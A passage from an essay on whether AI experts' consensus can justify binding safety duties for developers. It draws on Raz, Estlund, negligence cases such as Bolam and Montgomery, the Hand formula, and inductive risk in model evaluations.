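Evidence that a practice works is a reason to adopt it, but an authority also issues directives that people are supposed to follow even when they would have decided differently. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz tried to explain how this could be justified. On his service conception, which he revisits in *The Problem of Authority*, authorities are justified by the service they do for the people subject to them.

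The central idea is the normal justification thesis. A directive has authority over people if they would act better on the reasons they already have by trying to follow it than by relying on their own judgement. Climbers in bad weather, for example, already have reasons to get down safely. If they are more likely to manage it by obeying their guide than by debating each turn, the guide's instructions have authority over them. They should then follow the instructions rather than weigh them as one more opinion.

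A panel of AI experts could have authority over developers on similar terms, but the terms are demanding. Developers already have reasons to avoid endangering other people and to build useful products, and the panel's directives would have to reflect both. A panel that considered only danger might tell developers to build nothing. The directives would also have to be specific enough to follow, whereas the 2023 respondents only rated general statements.

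The panel must then improve on the developer's own judgement, which is harder than improving on a legislator's. A frontier developer knows its models better than outsiders do, and it employs many of the obvious candidates for the panel. A small company with no biologists might do well to follow a panel's directive on testing for biological risks, while a larger one with its own specialists might gain little from it. Raz's thesis allows for this, because an authority may be legitimate for some people and subjects but not others.

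Even a well-informed company may judge badly when safety costs it money. Participants in the 2023 workshop observed that laboratories might give up profit for safety only if their competitors did the same. A common directive could help each company do what it already has reason to do, if each expects the others to comply. A panel that cannot enforce its directives cannot give companies much assurance that others will comply.

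Many philosophers doubt that better judgement is enough to give anyone a right to command. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority*, for example, argues that Raz's normal justification thesis does not explain what makes a democratic authority legitimate. Even if that thesis is correct, a survey does not give its respondents authority.

### Are technical experts experts about "should"?

Condorcet's theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer, independent of how people vote. Whether audits reduce the risk of serious accidents is such a question, if one specifies the audits and the accidents, but whether developers should commission audits may not be. Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss the 2016 British referendum on whether the United Kingdom should remain in the European Union. They say that whether this question had a correct answer depends on how one interprets "should"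 and on what one thinks moral and political judgements are.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the theorem can apply to a standard that a society has constructed for itself, as long as the standard was in place before the vote. It does not require moral truths that hold everywhere. If a country had already settled how much risk a company may impose on the public, experts could be right or wrong about whether unaudited models exceed that limit. For frontier AI, most of the disagreement is about what the limit should be.

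Perhaps some people are experts on this kind of question as well. "Moral Experts", a 1972 article by the philosopher Peter Singer, argues that someone who understands moral concepts, can spot a bad argument and has time to gather the facts and think about them should reach a sound conclusion more often than someone without these advantages. It concludes that moral philosophers can be moral experts because they have these advantages. Singer (2024) returned to the article in a lecture on how moral philosophy has changed since 1969.

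Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, takes the opposite view but rejects four of the usual objections: that philosophers disagree too much, that there is no clear way to identify the experts, that morality is not objective enough for expertise, and that ordinary people do not follow experts' moral advice. If Archard is right, disagreement about morality is not enough reason to dismiss experts' moral opinions about AI.

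Most philosophers side with Singer. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries. The vast majority believed that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training and experience help people acquire it, but they disagreed about what that expertise consists of. The result illustrates the difficulty with expert surveys, since the respondents were judging the value of their own training.

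Even if Singer is right, his argument gives little reason to think that AI experts as such have moral expertise. On his account, people gain that expertise by practising moral reasoning, and training language models is not practice of that kind. A few of the named respondents to the 2023 survey, such as Toby Ord of the University of Oxford, are moral philosophers, and some engineers will have thought hard about the ethics of risk. But selecting respondents for technical and policy knowledge does not ensure that they have practised moral reasoning.

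A measure can reduce risk without being worth its cost. Suppose that auditing a model costs $20 million, including the cost of delay, and lowers the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. If money were all that mattered, the audit would be worth its cost whenever the accident would do more than $2 billion of damage, because 1% of $2 billion is $20 million. AI experts can help estimate the reduction in risk, and they may know what an audit costs. But the company and its customers pay for the audit, while the accident might harm or kill strangers. How to weigh the cost to one group against the risk to the other is a moral and political question.

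A respondent who agrees that developers "should" commission audits has presumably weighed the benefits of audits against their drawbacks, but hasn't said how. The agreement is therefore better evidence that audits reduce risk than that they are worth requiring.

### Building a consensus instead of polling for one

If surveys fall short of Miller's conditions, a more deliberate process might come closer. Bommasani (2025) proposes one in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. NeurIPS is a leading annual AI research conference, with more than 16,000 in-person attendees in 2024. Bommasani argues that the field has ways to produce evidence and to summarise it (chiefly the International AI Safety Report), but no established way to form a consensus about it. The proposal defines scientific consensus as general agreement among experts that builds on rigorous evidence as it accumulates,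 so a high score in an opinion poll would not qualify.

The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and the IPCC selects authors for their expertise while balancing countries, institutions, disciplines and gender. The authors seek agreement through repeated discussion rather than voting. Where they cannot agree, they report the uncertainty in standard terms and may describe the competing interpretations. This process addresses Miller's conditions fairly directly, because the authors have to settle what they mean, review several kinds of evidence and come from different backgrounds.

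Bommasani suggests that NeurIPS begin with inexpensive trials: a standing working group, a special track for papers on AI policy, and public debates with surveys before and after the conference. Surveying people twice is sensible because philosophers and psychologists agree so little about deliberation. Miller's review cites studies in which discussion led groups towards the truth and others in which it pushed them to extremes. The first survey would record opinions formed more independently, and the second would show whether the arguments had changed them.

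Bommasani acknowledges weaknesses in the proposal. NeurIPS depends heavily on funding from the AI industry, which has an interest in the policies under discussion. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage this as it manages conflicts of interest among reviewers, but a conference cannot step back from its sponsors as easily as a reviewer can decline a paper. Critics of the IPCC have also argued that seeking agreement favours expected outcomes over extreme ones, which are harder to estimate. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, which are a large part of the case for regulation.

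One suggested topic for such a consensus is which evaluations are state of the art, a phrase that the European Union's AI Act already uses in its requirements for the most capable models. Scientists could agree on which tests measure what they are meant to measure, and on what the tests cost to run. But Bommasani thinks that deciding how much of that cost to impose on developers goes beyond science. The IPCC similarly describes its work as relevant to policy but not prescriptive.

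### A reason that can be defeated

Suppose a future panel did meet the conditions. Its members were competent and reasonably independent, came from many institutions with different funders, and agreed on a specific audit scheme after examining several kinds of evidence. Lawmakers would then have a defeasible reason to require the scheme, meaning one that counts in its favour unless something defeats it. They could rely on the panel's agreement without repeating the experts' work, and those who rejected the scheme would owe an explanation.

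New evidence could show that the experts were wrong, for instance if audited models turned out to cause as many accidents as unaudited ones. Their agreement could also stop being good evidence without anyone showing that they were wrong, for instance if all the supporting studies turned out to have used the same faulty test. Lawmakers could also accept everything the panel said about risk but decide that the scheme cost too much, and the experts' agreement would not show that this decision was mistaken.

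## The view that professional opinion defines the duty of care

Lawmakers who treat expert agreement as evidence can set it aside if they learn the experts were wrong. For some questions about medical treatment, British courts have given professional opinion a stronger role. If a doctor did what a responsible group of doctors accepts as proper, the patient usually loses the case, even if the treatment turned out to be a mistake. Professional opinion then determines what the doctor owed the patient. If courts treated AI developers the same way, a good survey of expert opinion would come close to describing the developers' legal duties.

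### Negligence and the professional standard

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. The injured person has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and caused the harm by falling below the standard of care, which is normally what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances. Hurwitz and Lu illustrate this standard with *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case from 1837 in which a man's haystack caught fire by itself and damaged nearby buildings. Neighbours had warned him repeatedly about the danger, but he believed the stack was safe. The court held him liable because a reasonable person would have taken more care.

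Jurors can recognize ordinary carelessness, but few can tell whether a surgeon chose the right operation. There is a good case for letting the profession set the standard in such work. People who offer a skilled service invite others to rely on them for the skill of their profession, and its members know best what that skill consists of. Practitioners can also find out what their colleagues accept before they act, whereas a judge rules years after the harm. And when competent doctors disagree, a judge who picked a side would be making a medical decision without medical training. On this argument, professional agreement determines what a patient may fairly demand, even though it does not make a treatment work.

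English courts adopted roughly this position in *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam, a psychiatric patient, suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy. He complained that the hospital had not given him a relaxant drug, restrained his movements or warned him of the risk. The medical witnesses disagreed, according to the Hong Kong Polytechnic University's case summary, *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee 1957*. Some doctors would have thought certain of these precautions necessary, but many would not. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that "a responsible body of medical men skilled in that particular art" accepts as proper, and the jury found for the hospital.

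The test soon spread beyond medicine. The page *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* on isurv, an information service for surveyors, describes it as the widely accepted test of professional negligence in every field.

In 1983 the House of Lords, then the highest British court, held that under the test a patient cannot win merely by producing competent doctors who think a doctor's decision was wrong, if equally competent doctors support it. Showing afterwards that an operation was unnecessary is not enough either. The patient must prove that the doctor failed in a way that no doctor of ordinary skill would when acting with ordinary care.

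Under *Bolam*, professional opinion therefore mainly protects defendants, while people who want binding AI standards hope to use it against them. In the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, about 42% of respondents thought that laboratories should notify other laboratories before deploying a powerful model. If a court applied *Bolam* to that result, a developer who gave no notice could point to the many respondents who had not agreed, and would probably escape liability. Only near-unanimity would help an injured person. Respondents were nearly unanimous (98%) that laboratories should commission outside audits, but they did not say that no competent developer would release a model without one. The injured person would need to prove something close to that.

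### Limits on the profession's say

The House of Lords later clarified that judges need not accept whatever a group of professionals says. In 1984, two-year-old Patrick Bolitho suffered respiratory failure in a London hospital, which led to cardiac arrest and catastrophic brain damage. His family argued that a competent doctor would have put a tube into his airway in time. According to *Bolitho Test*, a summary by the law firm Timms Law, one of the hospital's experts thought his symptoms had suggested only a small risk of total respiratory failure, too small to justify such an invasive procedure. The trial judge found the family's argument appealing as a layman, but refused to substitute a layman's view for the experts'.

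In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords agreed that the expert's view was not illogical, and the family lost. But Lord Browne-Wilkinson also held that a court may reject a body of professional opinion that has no logical basis. The experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. He expected that judges would very rarely reject the genuine views of competent experts.

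The existing surveys have difficulty meeting even this mild requirement. A judge can test an expert's reasoning only by hearing it, and Schuett and colleagues collected agreement scores without asking respondents for their reasons. In *Bolitho*, by contrast, the court could follow the expert's comparison of a small risk with an unpleasant procedure.

The UK Supreme Court limited this view more fundamentally in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, and there was a 9–10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician knew this but did not tell her. The obstetrician withheld this information as a policy because most women who heard it would ask for a caesarean section, which she believed was against their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

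Scottish judges had applied *Bolam* and rejected the claim. A 1985 case supported their approach. In it, Lord Diplock argued that choosing which risks to mention required professional skill as much as any other part of a doctor's work did. He accepted that a judge, as a "highly educated man of experience", would naturally want to hear about the risks. But he thought that telling patients about risks unasked could only deter them from treatment they needed.

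The UK Supreme Court abandoned that approach. It held that doctors' expertise on the risks of an operation does not entitle them to decide whether to discuss those risks with the patient, who is entitled to choose which ones to run and may have non-medical reasons for the choice. The judges added that doctors differ in how much they tell patients partly because they differ in how much respect they think patients are owed, so courts applying *Bolam* here would be approving differences in attitude as though they were rival schools of medical science. A doctor must now take reasonable care to tell a patient about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant. The court refused to define a significant risk by a percentage, since significance depends on what the harm would mean for the patient's life and what the alternatives are.

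After *Montgomery*, courts still rely on professional opinion to decide which treatments a doctor must discuss. In the UK Supreme Court case *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a man had died after a cardiologist decided against anti-inflammatory drugs and did not mention them to him. His family argued that the court should decide which treatments were reasonable alternatives that a doctor had to discuss. The judges instead applied the professional test. A doctor need not mention a treatment she considers unreasonable, provided a responsible body of medical opinion supports her, even if other responsible doctors would have offered it. The judges feared that a different rule would require doctors to present options they thought medically wrong, which might lead patients to make worse decisions.

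Together, the two cases draw a distinction that is useful for AI. Experts can say what could go wrong with a model and which safeguards are technically reasonable, but their expertise does not entitle them to choose how much danger other people should accept. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues questioned estimated the probability of catastrophe, but their estimate doesn't show that anyone has to accept that risk. A post on the blog Practical Ethics similarly objects to judges treating a doctors' code of practice as the definitive statement of the law. It argues that this makes the doctor the definitive decision-maker and endangers the patients whom the law is supposed to protect.

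The comparison with patients is only partly valid. Montgomery could have asked for a caesarean if she had known the risk, but people who might be harmed by an AI system's cyberattack can't refuse the model's release, even if they are told about the danger. Somebody therefore has to decide for them.

### When a whole trade is careless

Outside the professions, courts have long refused to let an industry set its own standard of care. The best-known American authority is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision by Judge Learned Hand. Two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm off the Atlantic coast. Neither had a working radio receiver, so their crews missed the weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Few tugs carried reliable sets at the time, but Hand still held that the two tugs were unseaworthy and their owners liable.

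Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence. But he wrote that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt "new and available devices", and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Some tugs did carry radios, so the disregard in this case was not universal. The case is therefore weaker support than its famous sentence suggests for the idea that a court may condemn something everybody does.

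*Helling v. Carey* (1974), which concerned a profession, is stronger support. Barbara Helling had seen the same ophthalmologists for years before they tested the pressure in her eyes and found glaucoma. By then she was 32 and had permanently lost much of her sight. Expert witnesses on both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine pressure tests for patients under 40, because glaucoma affected only about one in 25,000 people of that age. The Washington Supreme Court still held the doctors negligent, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless, and the disease could cause blindness.

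Few courts in other states followed *Helling*, and Washington's legislature passed a statute the next year that was meant to restore the professional standard. The objection to the decision is that routine testing produces false alarms, because many people with raised eye pressure never develop glaucoma. Each false alarm leads to more appointments and perhaps unnecessary treatment. Ophthalmologists might have considered these drawbacks when they chose not to test everyone. A court that overrules a profession can also make mistakes, and it is less able to notice them because it knows less about the field.

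### The Hand formula

If custom does not settle what care requires, courts need some other way to work it out. Hand suggested one in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while nobody was aboard. He compared three quantities: the burden of a precaution (*B*), the probability of the accident (*P*) and the size of the loss if it happens (*L*). A defendant who omits the precaution is negligent if

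$$B < P \times L$$

When a precaution would reduce the risk without removing it, *P* has to be the reduction in probability that the precaution achieves.

In an invented example, a company plans to release an AI agent that manages other firms' computer systems. The agent might occasionally misunderstand an instruction and delete a customer's records. The company could add a program that holds back every irreversible command until it has confirmed what the customer wants. This program would cost $6 million a year, including the time customers lose waiting. It would reduce the annual chance of an accident that does $400 million of damage from 3% to 1%.

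The checker reduces the risk by two percentage points, and 2% of $400 million is $8 million. Since that is more than $6 million, the company owes the precaution. Its duty exceeds custom, because it must use a checker even though none of its competitors has one and no professional body has ever recommended one.

The calculation needs experts to estimate how much the checker would reduce risk. The company has a duty to use it only if it removes at least 1.5 percentage points of risk. If one group of experts estimates three points and another estimates half a point, the checker is worth $12 million a year by the first estimate and $2 million by the second, so the formula requires it only under the first. A mean agreement of 1.8 doesn't provide this estimate, because respondents might all agree strongly that companies should have checkers while disagreeing about their effect by a factor of six.

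The formula also shows a problem with endorsing practices one at a time. Suppose an annual outside inspection costs $3 million and prevents a third of accidents. For a company with no other safeguard, it would lower the risk from 3% to 2%, which is worth $4 million, so the company should buy it. But if the checker has already cut the risk to 1%, the inspection lowers it only to about 0.67%, which is worth about $1.3 million, less than the inspection costs. The formula would therefore require either precaution alone, but not both. Schuett and colleagues asked about 50 practices separately, so their respondents could endorse all of them without considering how much they overlap. Uuk and colleagues came closer to the right question by asking which ten measures would work best in combination.

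Courts seldom do this arithmetic explicitly, and for AI the numbers would often be guesses. Putting a price on deaths is also controversial. But the formula's terms are what a court would want to know about a safeguard, and they do not include a profession's approval.

### How courts use technical standards

To see how American courts handle this in practice, Hurwitz and Lu searched a legal database and found 107 decisions that discussed industry standards in a relevant way, involving products such as ladders, forklifts, helmets and cars. They do not claim that the collection is comprehensive or can support statistical conclusions. ChatGPT wrote the first draft of their case analysis from their summaries and outlines, and Hurwitz revised that draft. The results are best read as a guide to the questions that courts ask.

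Across these technologies, courts almost never treat compliance as conclusive. In one decision about an electricity company, the court treated the industry's safety code only as evidence of due care, but treated the company's breach of a government permit as negligence in itself. The main exceptions also depend on positive law. For example, a Michigan statute largely shielded drug makers from liability for federally approved drugs until its repeal took effect in 2024. In design-defect lawsuits, by contrast, Pennsylvania courts exclude evidence that a product met industry standards, reasoning that it shifts attention from the product to the manufacturer's behaviour.

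Relying on a standard may do little to help a company in court. In the recent case *Benavides v. Tesla*, which followed a fatal crash, Tesla cited an engineering standard that sorts automated driving systems into levels. It argued that its driving software was at a level that requires a driver to supervise it at all times. The judge allowed the evidence, but the jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

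Courts also ask when a standard appeared and who wrote it. A Mississippi court refused to accept a standard published in 1975 as proof by itself of what an industry had known in 1974. Another court let an expert use a later standard for the narrower purpose of showing that a safer design had been feasible. In a Wisconsin case, there was evidence that the committee behind a "consensus" standard might not have represented a broad cross-section of those concerned. A lawyer could raise the same doubt about the 2023 survey, because many of its respondents came from AI companies.

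Hurwitz and Lu expect AI standards to enter lawsuits in the same way, as evidence. Expert witnesses will use them to explain competent development, and both sides will use them to argue about which precautions were feasible. Courts are unlikely to treat them as defining the duty of care, or as a safe harbour for companies that comply. One reason is that custom has authority because it reflects accumulated experience, and a young industry has little of it. Courts may also take a long time to develop a firm rule, because companies can settle early cases before an appeal. Reports in January 2026 described such a settlement in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a prominent wrongful-death case about an AI chatbot and a teenage user.

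An expert survey could still matter in a negligence case. If an unaudited model caused harm in 2026, the injured person could use the 2023 results to show that specialists had recommended audits three years earlier. It would then be hard for the developer to argue that audits were an unknown precaution. The existence of radio receivers played roughly the same role in *The T.J. Hooper*. The court would still have to decide whether an audit would have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost.

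### Whether AI developers form a profession

The argument for deference is much stronger if building AI is a profession like medicine. Courts apply the professional standard mostly to people who belong to self-regulating professions. Doctors need a licence, and if they are careless they can lose it as well as being sued. Computer scientists and the engineers who build AI models need no licence. Hurwitz and Lu think this may make courts less willing to presume that whatever AI companies do is reasonable. But they also point out that manufacturers' representatives, who are not licensed doctors, often advise surgeons during operations on how to use a device and may understand it better than anyone else in the room. They think it would be odd to judge these representatives by a lower standard, especially one that left a jury to make sense of the technical details.

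Sharma (2025), writing in the *Washington University Law Review*, proposes turning AI engineering into a profession. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products. They would train to a common standard, follow mandatory technical and ethical guidelines, and answer to tribunals of their peers that could end their careers. The proposal draws on the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when developers produced hundreds of AI tools to help hospitals diagnose patients and predict the spread of the disease. They built, tested and released some within four weeks. Later studies found basic errors in how developers had trained or tested the tools and concluded that none was ready for patients, though hospitals had already used them. In a licensed profession, such errors would be malpractice. Engineers could also refuse an order to release a product too early, because they might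 lose their licence for obeying it.

Another legal scholar, Bryan Choi, has considered treating software engineers as professionals in malpractice cases. Sharma reports that Choi doubts a professional standard would suit AI engineers, because their field is young and has not agreed on its standards. Sharma replies that these are reasons to professionalise, since the process would force the field to mature. This is a good argument for creating a profession, but it does not help a court deciding a case today, when no professional body exists to say what counts as competent work.

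The broad agreement in the 2023 survey does not answer Choi, because respondents agreed only on general statements, whereas doctors who accept a practice under *Bolam* can usually describe how to carry it out. Many respondents also came from universities and non-profit organisations. Their views are useful for policy advice, but *Bolam* refers to people skilled in the work itself, and a defendant could fairly object that some respondents had never trained a model.

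Licensing would not remove the limits courts have set on the authority of professional opinion. Ophthalmologists were a well-organised profession when the court in *Helling* overruled them, and so were obstetricians when the court in *Montgomery* stopped letting the medical profession set the standard for disclosure.

### What experts endorse and what companies do

Evidence of custom shows what members of a trade do, while an expert survey shows what people think the trade ought to do. In medicine the two tend to coincide because doctors generally use the treatments they think are proper, but AI companies had mostly not yet tried the audits that respondents endorsed in 2023. A lawyer would need company records, published safety policies or staff testimony to establish a custom.

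If the duty of care followed custom, it could fall as well as rise. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) explains how, using an idea the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. For years, engineers had recorded damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. As the schedule slipped, managers began to expect those who opposed a launch to show that it was unsafe, instead of expecting engineers to show that it was safe. On the night before the disaster, engineers argued against launching in freezing weather, and managers overruled them. In Vaughan's account, those who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe.

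Barkett and colleagues describe four mechanisms behind this kind of drift:

- pressure to keep to a schedule or beat a competitor
- false confidence from earlier successes
- divisions within an organisation that keep warnings from the people who could act on them
- overseers who gradually lose their independence

They see all four at the leading AI companies, which compete intensely and write, carry out and enforce many of their own safety tests. Unlike an established industry, a new one has no older standard against which people can measure the drift, so whatever companies do becomes the baseline. A court that judged each developer by the conduct of the others would then lower its expectations every time competition led them all to skip the same precaution.

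The evidence that this is happening in AI is suggestive at best. Barkett and colleagues rely on three famous disasters, chosen because investigators documented them thoroughly, and these cannot show how often drift ends in failure. They acknowledge that "consistency is not proof". A company that loosens its safety policy may be giving way to competitors, or it may have learned that a precaution was useless. To tell the difference, they propose checking whether the revisions follow new safety findings or rivals' product launches. Tying a legal duty to custom is dangerous because the duty would weaken whichever reason companies had for loosening their policies.

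A defender of professional opinion can reply that surveys avoid this problem because respondents say what developers should do, even when their own employers do something else. In 2023, a standard based on respondents' endorsement of outside audits would have required much more than developers were doing.

Law can also raise the standard of professional practice. Hurwitz and Lu describe how American courts began to accept X-ray images as evidence in 1897, when cautious doctors still regarded the technique as something of a toy. Surgeons were soon advised to X-ray every difficult case, if only to protect themselves against lawsuits, and X-rays became standard practice.

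But opinions can shift along with conduct. The people who approved the *Challenger* launch would presumably have said in an anonymous survey that the seals were safe enough. Researchers could check for this by surveying a similar group on the 2023 statements every year and comparing the answers with what companies had done in the meantime.

Using a survey to define the duty of care would also change what the survey measures. Today, an engineer who answers "strongly agree" in an anonymous questionnaire creates no legal risk for their employer. If the answers set the legal standard, the same response could help someone win a lawsuit against the company, so the company would have a strong interest in how its staff replied.

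## The view that binding norms need public authority

The people an AI model might harm usually cannot refuse its release, so someone has to decide for them how much risk a developer may impose. Defenders of public authority think that only an institution that answers to those people may make that decision. A legislature is the clearest example, because voters can remove its members, and a regulator can qualify if a legislature appoints and supervises it. On this view, experts advise these institutions, but even a panel that was always right would have no power of its own to bind a developer.

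### The expert/boss fallacy

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund makes perhaps the best-known argument for separating expertise from the right to rule. He defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by giving commands. This differs from brute power, since a state can jail people who had no duty to obey it.

Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others which ones those are, though many defenders of democracy resist both claims. But he thinks it is a mistake, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy, to infer that the people who know best should be in charge. He replies to the would-be ruler: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A sick person does well to defer to a doctor, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have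 never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis, and Estlund denies that expertise can supply it. Raz, by contrast, thinks better judgement can justify authority if obeying that authority helps people act on reasons they already have.

Estlund argues, for example, that even if the pope had direct access to God's will, it would not follow that a state could coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. The atheists would be wrong about the pope, but not crazy or vicious, and their doubt would still count against coercing them.

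Estlund concludes from such cases that nobody has authority or legitimate coercive power over another person without a justification that all "qualified" points of view could accept. Some points of view are disqualified, so a Nazi cannot veto a law by objecting to racial equality. But a view can be mistaken and still be qualified. Estlund leaves the full list of disqualifications open.

He argues that rule by those who know best, which he calls epistocracy, fails this requirement whoever the rulers are. Landa and Pevnick (2019) distinguish two objections behind this conclusion. One is that people will reasonably disagree about who knows best. The other is that even a group that did know more might be biased in ways that spoiled its decisions. John Stuart Mill, for example, wanted to give educated people extra votes. Education probably improves political judgement, but educated people also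 tend to be richer, and their wealth may bias them enough to cancel the benefit. Even if someone corrected for wealth, a sceptic could reasonably suspect other, undiscovered biases.

Suppose a legislature gave the 51 respondents to the 2023 survey the power to write audit rules. A member of the public could object that almost half of them worked for the companies the rules would govern, and a developer could object that others worked for organisations devoted to AI risk and might exaggerate it. These objections would matter even if they were wrong, as long as the doubt was reasonable. Choosing different experts would probably just raise different objections.

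The requirement is limited in scope because Estlund's claim, as Lippert-Rasmussen (2012) points out in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, is only about comparing people's wisdom on political questions of value. A reasonable person can hardly deny that microbiologists know more than most people about how to culture a virus. Estlund's argument therefore does not challenge the reliability premise. It concerns who may decide that a reduction in risk is worth the burdens it brings, and who may impose that decision.

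A legislature can also be wrong, so Estlund has to explain why its decisions bind. Fairness alone can't explain it, because a coin toss is also fair. He compares democracy to trial by jury. A jailer who thinks a verdict was mistaken still may not free a properly convicted prisoner. The verdict has this force partly because trials have some tendency to reach the truth, which any reasonable person can recognise without agreeing that one class of citizens is wiser than another. Estlund thinks that people would be wrong to refuse consent to such a system if asked, and that it therefore has authority over them as if they had consented. He argues that the same holds for democratic lawmaking. If so, a clumsy audit law could bind a developer even though a panel's excellent recommendation could not.

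### Objections to the acceptability requirement

The economist Bryan Caplan suggested that this argument was circular, because general acceptability sounds like a democratic test. In *General Acceptability Doesn't Presuppose Democracy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund replied that the requirement does not assume that authority must be democratic. It could have favoured experts, if there had been experts whom every qualified point of view could accept.

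Lippert-Rasmussen's objection is harder to answer. If the mere suspicion of undiscovered bias is enough to reject extra votes for the educated, it is also enough to reject equal votes, because majorities have often turned out to be biased. A country has to use some voting system, so an objection that applies to all of them cannot count against only one. Lippert-Rasmussen adds that Estlund's picture of rule by a tiny elite leaves out milder arrangements. For example, judges' votes might count for more in a referendum on criminal justice, and teachers' votes in one on education. AI specialists could claim a similar privilege in votes on AI.

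This objection weakens the general case against giving experts extra weight. It does less to support a panel of today's AI experts, because many have known financial ties to the companies concerned. The worry about them therefore does not depend on undiscovered bias.

Others think the requirement can be outweighed. *The Right to a Competent Electorate* concedes that letting only competent citizens vote seems to violate it, but argues that universal suffrage is a greater injustice, because citizens have a right to be governed competently by anyone who holds power over them. On that view, a legislature that regulated AI in ignorance would also wrong the people it governed.

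One can also argue against expert rule without relying on Estlund's requirement. *Authority and Expertise* starts from the idea that an expert's authority makes up for other people's unreliability, so it is justified only if those people can adopt a policy of obeying the expert without being unreliable in much the same way. Legislators who cannot tell a good safety evaluation from a bad one may be no better at telling which evaluators to obey.

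Lippert-Rasmussen argues on more practical grounds that people may resist a decision experts impose but accept one after losing a vote. The best result experts can achieve may therefore be worse than the second-best result a democracy can achieve. If companies fought a panel's strict audit rule in court but complied with a somewhat weaker statute, the statute would protect people better.

### The value judgement in "safe enough"

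In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgments when they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, he said we should want much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one *inductive risk*. If Rudner is right, experts can't settle the facts about an AI model and leave every question of value to the public.

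The statement that a model is safe enough to release involves the same judgement. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *L* the harm of releasing it if it is, and *D* the loss from withholding it if it is safe. Releasing it has the lower expected cost when

$$pL < (1-p)D, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p < \frac{D}{D+L}$$

If releasing a dangerous model would be nine times as bad as withholding a safe one, the company should release a model when *p*, the probability that it is dangerous, is below 10%. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Two evaluators who both put the probability at 5% could therefore disagree about whether the model was safe enough to release, even if they agreed on all the facts.

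The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses; they can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. The evaluators would then report only the 5%. This is good advice, but it doesn't remove the problem. Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the right probability.

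The philosopher Heather Douglas showed in 2000 that such choices also arise earlier in research. One of her examples was a study of whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists had to classify slides of rat liver, some of which were ambiguous. Counting the borderline cases as cancer makes regulators more likely to restrict a harmless exposure, and counting them as benign makes regulators more likely to permit a harmful one.

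People who test AI models face similar choices. They have to decide whether a partly correct recipe for a toxin counts as a success, and how many attempts to make. If a model fails at a dangerous task in 299 independent attempts in a row, testers can be 95% confident that it succeeds less than 1% of the time. After 459 failures in a row, they can be 99% confident. No fact about the model determines which level of confidence is enough. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a legal analysis, likewise observes that even "technical" safety standards involve value judgments made under uncertainty, such as how much risk is acceptable.

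Douglas holds that values can help scientists decide how much evidence to demand, but cannot take the place of evidence. For AI, a public body could say in advance which mistakes it most wants to avoid, and evaluators could disclose the choices they made. Without such guidance, evaluators have to rely on their own view of which mistakes are worse, or on their employer's.

### Three routes for standards bodies

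Standards bodies face this problem on a larger scale. The European Commission asks European standards bodies to write "harmonised" standards, and AI systems that meet them are presumed to comply with the AI Act's corresponding requirements. In *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) ask how these bodies will handle "hard normative questions", meaning those that require choosing between interpretations of a value such as fairness, or deciding which trade-offs between competing interests are acceptable. One example is how much bias to allow in a recruitment system.

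The standards bodies could answer such questions themselves. Laux and colleagues object that their process is largely technical, gives industry great influence, and tends to exclude the public. It might also fail to produce answers. The European Union's 52-member expert group on AI spent nine months on ethics guidelines without agreeing on any red lines, and its final text lists "critical concerns" instead.

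Standards bodies could instead write an existing consensus into their standards, drawing for example on national laws and human rights treaties. Laux and colleagues find that ISO has usually done this. During the development of ISO 26000, a standard on social responsibility, ISO's consumer policy committee wanted a document that companies could be certified against. An advisory group with more varied members replied that ISO had no authority to set social obligations, which were a matter for governments. ISO published guidance without requirements, so companies cannot be certified against it.

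Even finding a consensus on ISO 26000 was difficult. Delegates disagreed about the precautionary principle, which broadly says that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for failing to prevent serious harm, and about whether precautions had to be cost-effective. Some governments worried that the draft would affect their obligations under international law, and delegates who were supposed to act as independent experts began to defend their governments' positions. The final text mostly kept to principles that were already well accepted.

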